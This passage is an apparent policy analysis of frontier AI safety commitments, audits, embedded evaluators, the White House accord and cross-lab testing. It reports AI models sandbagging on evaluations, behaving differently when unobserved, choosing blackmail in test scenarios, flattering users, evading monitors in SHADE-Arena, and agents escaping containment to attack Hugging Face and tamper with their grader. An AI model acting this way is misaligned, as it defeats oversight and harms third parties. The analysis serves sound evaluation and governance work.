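| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
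| Microsoft, first to second (2026) | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, first to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the last two columns. Under a stricter definition, 30% were silent. xAI made the other four revisions Zhu traced and published no account of any of them.

Some of the unannounced changes directly concern outside testing. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. In the second, it kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation and did not mention the difference in its list of twelve changes. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the numbers and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

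Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, but the replacement covered only those that exceeded them. By contrast, Meta openly listed its 2026 change in how it responds to a high-risk model, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The revisions also added 173 commitments. If these are included, slightly under half of all the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. These figures weight all changes equally, but a new commitment to write a report may not make up for losing a promise to delay a release.

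Companies were also vaguer about weakenings. In their accounts, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But they did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings at all, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies seem to have described weakenings vaguely more often than they omitted them. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives, and notes that the people who write such accounts may be more eager to describe what they have added.

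The exact percentages deserve some caution. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had fully identified a change or named only the general area, but agreed much more about whether a commitment had changed at all. Zhu has published the passages and decisions, so readers can check them.

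### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2026 revision had the most material changes in Zhu's study, and it altered the best-known kind of promise in these frameworks. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't comply with the matching safety procedures. The May 2025 version still promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival, and a footnote in the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. But neither promise was conditional on Anthropic being in the lead.

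Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its lead over competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, and would delay development and release as needed. It could end the delay once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

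In its announcement, Anthropic explained that it had loosened its promises because it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment" and because some risks need a collective response. It therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. It did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

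A company reasons this way when it expects its rivals to free-ride on its pause and gain ground. If Anthropic is behind, its pause may not make the public much safer either, because another company has the most dangerous model. If it is ahead, it loses less by pausing and the pause does more good, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a leader prefers to pause when the danger is high. A conditional promise may also be more credible, since a company under pressure is more likely to keep a promise when it has less to lose by keeping it.

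But the condition removes the promise when it may matter most. If two developers are about equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to pause even if both followed Anthropic's rule. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and outsiders can't check that judgment because they can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels, so it withdrew the promise before it would have been hardest to keep. Rivals and legislators may reasonably wonder whether other demanding promises will last any longer.

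The new policy also seems to conflict with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise made no exception for a company without a lead. Anthropic could argue that it has kept its word because each company sets its own thresholds, so the Seoul wording does little to constrain a company.

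Other developers have made similar exceptions. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without them. That September, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others have grounds to lower theirs, even though none has broken its own policy.

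These clauses are a poor substitute for the conditional commitments in Han and colleagues' model, which give a rival a reason to agree to be safe. Anthropic's clause about its lead gives competitors no such reason, and they can release Anthropic from its promise by catching up.

### What a breach costs

Few developers, if any, seem to have faced clear consequences for breaking a voluntary safety commitment. The White House commitments came with no penalties and, as Wang and colleagues stress, nobody was assigned to monitor them. The Seoul signatories that never published a framework didn't lose access to later schemes. Mistral, for example, went on to sign the EU code and the Paris call.

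xAI offers a more specific case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the accompanying report on the model, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and SaferAI cites an assessment that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, no longer had them. xAI was nevertheless among the six companies in the White House accord a year later.

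Breaking commitments may have harmed companies in less visible ways. SaferAI cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public ratings, especially where their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But the studies by SaferAI, Wang and colleagues, and Zhu did not measure whether companies lost customers, staff or investment because they broke a commitment.

The clearest penalty now comes from California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, which allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, one fine would be less than 0.2% of annual sales. One fine would also not offset the $6 million that a developer gained by skipping the test in the earlier example, though several might.

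Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. The law tries to discourage this by requiring a company that materially changes its rules to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires an explanation of how and why a framework changed. Zhu objects that a company can meet both requirements without listing each commitment it altered, and proposes requiring such a list. Without one, an auditor who checks conduct only against the current text will treat every unannounced weakening as the new standard.

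Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for many revisions, but it didn't do so for version 3.0. Its separate compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but readers can't check the list against the texts because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions.

There is little evidence so far that California's law has made revisions more transparent. In the three revisions Zhu traced from before the law took effect, companies' own accounts of their changes failed to fully identify 60% of the material ones. In the five from afterward, the figure was 67%. Eight revisions by different companies are too few to attribute the increase to the law.

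## Outside audits and certification of AI developers

Zhu found weakened commitments by comparing companies' published documents. Checking whether a developer ran its safety tests properly requires information that companies keep private. In the autumn of 2026, several developers promised to show some of this information to outside auditors.

### What a public report can't establish

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 15% on a test of the skills needed to make a biological weapon, and its policy requires extra safeguards at 40%. Readers could draw the wrong conclusion even if every number in the report is accurate.

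A developer's safety report names the model tested but not the version, and developers keep many versions of each model, such as copies saved at different stages of training or adapted for particular customers. Readers can buy access to the released version but can't compare it with the tested one, which only the developer holds. An auditor with access to both can build a statistical signature of each and check whether they match.

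Elicitation is harder to check. Testers can report that they made ten attempts at each task with certain tools, but not how much higher the score would have been with better prompts or extra training. The auditor has to try those methods, preferably on a version of the model without safeguards that answers every request. The auditor may also have to look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Even then, the auditor can say only that a certain amount of effort failed to bring out the ability.

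A report can also leave out unfavourable runs. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the threshold each time it takes the test. A developer that runs the test eleven times has a 91% chance of getting at least one reassuring score. If it publishes only that score, readers can't distinguish it from a single honest run. An auditor would need the test logs and staff interviews to find the omitted runs. It would also help if the developer stated before testing how many runs it would make and which score would count.

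Logs don't help auditors if someone has deleted the unfavorable entries. Auditors can look for undisclosed training runs by tracking how a company uses its computing power, but a test of a few hundred questions uses so little that it would be much easier to hide.

A developer might release a product with different safeguards from those it tested. A product includes filters, instructions and software tools as well as a model, and a developer can loosen a filter a month after release without changing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "configuration drift". To catch it, an auditor needs to see the released product's settings and be told promptly of any changes. The paper recommends that a certificate lapse, or drop to a lower level, when the facts behind it change.

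Giving auditors access to a model does not make a poor test better at predicting how the model will behave. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they think nobody is watching.

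### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Evaluation against standards is difficult at present because, as the paper acknowledges, no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI.

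The paper's four levels differ in what an auditor could find:

| Level of assurance | Typical length | Rough cost | What an audit could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
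| 2. Moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

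Level 2 should be enough to catch a company that carelessly picked its best run, but catching one that deliberately hid the other runs might take level 4.

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. According to the paper, level 1 was achievable in January 2026, level 2 was expected to be achievable by the middle of that year, and levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

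The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even if they are several times too low, a large developer could easily afford level 2. Delay and the exposure of secrets are probably greater obstacles.

According to the paper, auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, how it uses its computing hardware, and who decides on releases. Otherwise, an audit can be right about the company's best-known product and still miss a more dangerous model that only its staff use.

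Auditors could protect a developer's secrets by working on its premises or using monitored laptops. They could also form "clean teams" like those used in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The test environment should also prevent the developer from seeing the auditor's questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the secrets and the questions, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

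The paper proposes that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would restore some of the force of the unravelling argument, because a refusal would count as bad news.

The paper's independence rules also come largely from finance. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and staff should observe a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and its auditor. An audit firm should not depend heavily on any one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in AI auditing. A firm that audited six frontier developers for equal fees and did no other work would earn about 17% of its income from each.

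Auditors' fees should not depend on their findings, but the paper argues that this rule is not enough, because an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. The Gujarat trial supports this concern. The paper called for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. It also proposes a body to accredit auditors and inspect their work, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors would do part of this job, but it would let developers help decide who may audit them.

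Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well but would also gain from more demand for it. The framework mainly covers closed models, and the paper says only part of it applies to open ones.

### Invited evaluators

Practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, while a few received early or privileged access. They usually worked under confidential contracts and produced one-time assessments. Developers sometimes didn't name them. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at level 1. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models.

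An invited evaluator may get very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its public release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

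SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a standard for the conditions in which evaluators work. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The standard also calls for evaluators to choose their own methods, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payment that depends on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts with developers, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily.

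Evaluators also have a free-riding problem. If they all refused to test a model in less than 20 days, a developer would have to allow the time or release its model without an outside test. But an evaluator that accepts five days may get access that a stricter competitor loses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's disclosure helps readers judge how much weight to give its findings, but AEF-1 evidently didn't ensure that SecureBio had enough time.

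Evaluators can also be too close to the companies they test. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power, and it acknowledges that this encourages it to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff.

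METR's openness about these ties is useful, but the ties would be hard to eliminate. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. As one compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* would let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical parts of an audit but not lead it.

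### Embedded evaluators

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge for his company that month. Both pledges are more ambitious than giving evaluators a few days with a finished model.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner six days later. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report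 it.

Such access would let an evaluator check most of the claims in the biological example, including how the company chose which runs to publish. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A critical report could hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest.

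On the day Anthropic's partnership with Accenture was announced, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture appears not to meet this condition. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name other evaluators.

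OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and of monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
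- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

OpenAI says it will give the assessors access to unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, and let them talk with staff, as each evaluation requires. This is much more access than evaluators usually get, but each assessor sees only part of the company. Transluce's pilot, for instance, lasts six weeks and covers one group of internal tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles technical assistance more than an audit.

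According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

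These restrictions matter most when an auditor is looking for something the company hasn't thought to show, or would prefer not to. An employee who knows about ten unpublished test runs may not mention them if a manager is listening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and considers the partners credible, but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems fair. So far Anthropic has promised broad access to a firm with other business at stake, while OpenAI has given specialist evaluators narrower access.

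### The White House accord

OpenAI says its pilot also supports its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord takes up about a page, plus signatures. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to do four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. Set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
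2. Empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. Designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

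The language about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. For now the accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

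The third point is weaker than it appears, because an auditor has to assess whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer planned a short biology test with little elicitation and carried it out as planned, its auditor could truthfully report that the control worked. The auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four points requires the company to publish them.

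On 3 December, officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord, as CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

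These dates make shirking easier to spot, since a company will either have hired an auditor by the end of the year or not. But the auditors may start a month before the standards for the controls they will examine are ready. The board committees could also meet before an auditor has finished even a level 1 audit. The White House did not announce a date for a first audit report.

The accord also doesn't define independence. A developer that hired a strict auditor and gave it broad access would get the same credit as one that hired a lenient auditor for a week.

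### What a management certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. A certification firm checks whether the organisation has such a system and follows it.

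Like Responsible Care's certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the management system, so it doesn't mean any particular model has passed a safety test. The standard sets no maximum score on tests of dangerous abilities and no minimum effort for testers trying to bring those abilities out.

The certificate is still of some use to a safety auditor, because a company with a working management system is more likely to have kept records of who approved a release and what they knew. But a hospital shouldn't rely on the certificate to decide whether a model is safe.

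Open specifications, such as those of the Appia Foundation, let anyone judge whether the requirements are demanding enough. To check whether a developer has met them, an examiner would still need the test logs, model versions and product settings.

### Making checks compulsory

Kokotajlo thinks the balance of power between developers and evaluators will change only when laws require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no such law existed. It noted that the EU's AI Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

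Starting in 2028, the US state of Illinois will require AI developers to undergo audits. Developers can therefore release models without being subject to this requirement for at least a year after the accord's first deadline.

Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Frontier AI companies would have to:

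- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", drawing on the technical expertise of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, so a developer could avoid them only by giving up that market. By contrast, it can leave the White House accord without directly losing customers.

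The government has published no draft law and no starting date. It hasn't decided how to define frontier companies, whether by computing power, capability, revenue or something else, or how to protect trade secrets during an evaluation. The announcement also didn't address a parliamentary committee's recommendation to limit how the government can use information that companies volunteer about incidents, though the government has separately agreed to explore such limits. They could affect the quality of audits, because staff who fear that an admission will lead to prosecution have a reason to tell an evaluator less.

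Compulsory audits can still be poor, as many were in Gujarat. Australia's proposed duty to "allow" evaluation does not specify who would choose the evaluator, who would pay, or how long the evaluation could last. If the law leaves those decisions to developers, an evaluator in Australia could have to choose between four days with the model and no access, as SecureBio did.

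## Shared safety tests among AI developers: cost and exposure

Outside evaluators often lack time or access. A rival developer has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and a commercial motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold, and both published their findings on 27 August.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

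Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through their public APIs, which let outside programmers send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked many of the test prompts. Neither handed over an unreleased model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

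In Anthropic's largest test, one version of Claude played users in invented situations, such as a financial firm that wanted to sell risky products to a retired widow. Another version of Claude scored how the tested model behaved. Anthropic also put the models in fictional scenarios where they could commit blackmail. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model had to carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model noticing.

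Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". It judged o3 and o4-mini to behave as well as its own models overall, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for drug recipes and advice on planning attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In a modified version of the blackmail scenario, o3 chose blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%.

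OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, made false statements and schemed against their users or developers. Claude did very well at keeping a password secret, but jailbreaks worked on it more often than on o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.

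These results are more useful for finding faults than for ranking the companies, because each company's tools suited some models better than others. Anthropic ran many of its tests through software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. One of OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias. It replayed prompts written to defeat OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. Claude also acted as judge in Anthropic's tests, although it usually couldn't see which model it was scoring. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

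The companies kept some information private. Anthropic couldn't run tests that require reading a model's hidden reasoning, whereas OpenAI could quote passages of Claude's reasoning in its report. Anthropic removed dangerous details from the conversations it published. The companies also showed each other their results before publication to reduce misunderstandings.

By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so Anthropic's findings described models that OpenAI was already replacing. The exercise could help both companies improve later models, but it couldn't have delayed the release of a dangerous one.

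### Plans for more tests between rivals

Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers with less effort. A developer can also test rivals' models that are already on sale without asking, so an agreement mainly adds the ability to test with relaxed filters. For example, an Anthropic study led by members of its fellowship programme used over 300,000 scenarios that forced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose between competing principles.

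OpenAI and Anthropic considered a second exercise in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks that September. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS News' *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, which relays the report, their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement early in the year. A person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had finalized the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July. Each company would have used the other's API and promised not to keep the other's data. According to the Taiwanese 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, the agreement would again have excluded unreleased models.

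The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) instead says the negotiations were still under way in September. That is probably a misreading, since reports closer to the original place them earlier in the year. Neither company would comment, and there is no public evidence that a second exercise took place.

Elon Musk wants rivals to test each other's models before release, which would be much more useful to the public and much more revealing. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that he first suggested peer review in July 2026, along with a call every few weeks for the leading companies to discuss safety problems. In September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. He admitted the method might not be perfect but thought it would be far more likely to find problems. His rivals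 had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

Musk's scheme would require 72 tests if nine companies each examined one model from every other company. A company would gain by exaggerating a fault in a competitor's model if that delayed the model's launch, so a neutral party would have to settle disputes. American developers would probably refuse to let Chinese developers examine an unreleased model, whatever the safety benefit.

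The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of 2025 is much less intrusive, because a member can warn the others without giving them access to its model. But the agreement relies on what each company chooses to pass on, whereas the airlines' data pool draws on automatic flight recorders. The other members therefore can't easily tell whether a company that shares little has found little or is withholding what it found, and a company could read every warning while contributing none.

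### What safety tests cost

Neither company published the cost of the 2025 exercise, but Anthropic seems to have found it more burdensome than OpenAI did. OpenAI called the tests "straightforward to run", while Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote of a "substantial logistical investment". Anthropic's report has eight authors, and its testing took place in June and early July. If all eight had worked on nothing else for five weeks, Anthropic's testing would have taken 40 weeks of staff time. This estimate is rough, because some authors may have contributed only a few days and other employees may have helped.

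The computing probably cost little by comparison. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated auditor examined each of six models 50 times, for about half an hour each time. The total, about 150 hours of conversation between two models, is very little computing for a developer that serves millions of customers.

Human comparisons can be more expensive. To judge whether a model is dangerous, evaluators often need to know how well skilled people do on the same tasks. Skilled people spent more than 1,500 hours on 563 attempts at tasks in HCAST, a set that METR uses to measure what models can do unaided. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, their time would cost over $150,000. Evaluators can reuse these results for every model they test, so developers would save money by sharing them.

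The best figures for computing costs come from tests of capability, not safety. The FrontierMath runs on Erdős problems, open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, used over $220,000 of computing. Gundlach and co-authors found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls quickly, but that much of the progress in top scores has depended on more expensive models. If the same is true of safety tests, checking for known dangers will get cheaper, but a thorough search for new ones will become harder to afford.

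A $220,000 expense is small for a frontier developer, but it would be over 2% of the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Cost therefore better explains weak testing by outsiders than a large developer's refusal to test. The only published figures for a whole safety audit are rough estimates, such as those in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### Tests that harmed other companies

In 2026, safety tests also harmed companies that had never agreed to take part. During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their containment environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents also tried to compromise the system grading them, so the test would have measured their abilities poorly even if nobody had been harmed.

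Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Fladgate reports that Google and Meta also confirmed containment failures. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

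These accidents make an open protocol for cybersecurity tests harder to write. If dozens of organisations can run the test, each has to contain the model, and one mistake may harm someone uninvolved. The protocol should therefore specify how to isolate the model, who watches it and who can stop the test. A company that skips these precautions saves money while others bear most of the risk. Some evaluators may need insurance before a developer will give them a model with its safeguards switched off.

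Halting the tests prevents another accident, but outsiders then learn less about the models most likely to cause one. A common containment standard could shorten these pauses, because a developer would know what an evaluator had to fix before testing could resume.

### What rivals could learn

Developers worry about giving away information as well as about the expense. The public record contains examples of some kinds of exposure but not others:

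| What a rival could learn | Documented case |
|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do | The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model |
| How to elicit a model's abilities | No known leak from a safety test, though GPT-6 Astra's results on one benchmark show how valuable a set-up can be |
| When a model will be released | No known leak from a safety test |
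| Where a model is weak | OpenAI and Anthropic published faults in each other's models in 2025 |

The first case arose from an accident, so it doesn't show that a well-run test would reveal as much. But competitors did learn from it that OpenAI had an unreleased model capable of a serious attack. Excluding unreleased models from tests between rivals avoids this exposure, but it also means the tests can find dangers only after customers have the model.

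Evaluators often get little notice before a launch, so a rival that learned of a testing request could guess that a launch was close. The rival might then bring forward its own launch and cut short its tests.

Publishing a model's weakness can embarrass its developer without helping competitors build a better model. When OpenAI revealed how often Claude refused questions, Anthropic could fix the problem, and other companies learned little about how to train a model like Claude. Publishing is riskier if the report includes a jailbreak that still works. Evaluators can usually avoid this by telling the developer first and giving it time to respond before they publish.

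In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) relays an account from two people who knew about the negotiations over embedded evaluators. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October 2026 because the companies feared losing trade secrets. Only weeks earlier, both companies had promised not to restrict evaluators.

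Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish. But it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. OpenAI's position is better because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

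The companies also discussed banning an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. This would make it harder to carry secrets from one to the other, but it conflicts with the advice that auditors shouldn't depend on one client, since an evaluator might then earn nearly all its income from a single developer while the work lasted. The ban would also make evaluators even scarcer.

Developers sometimes volunteer information they might be expected to protect. In December 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how its base models (models before their final stages of training) had improved over time. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI suggested using the measure to help the industry control its pace. Rivals could learn from it how quickly OpenAI was advancing, but not how OpenAI was doing so. A company may be more willing to reveal its competitive position than its methods.

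### Three disputed benchmarks

A published test becomes much less useful if a model has been trained on its answers. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded from an audit that the training data of leading models had included some of the problems and that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. This could have happened by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of text and code from the internet, where published problems tend to end up.

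The audit also covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Developers have reason to complain about such faults in a benchmark of useful skills, but they would have less reason to complain in a test for dangerous abilities, where the faults would make their models look safer.

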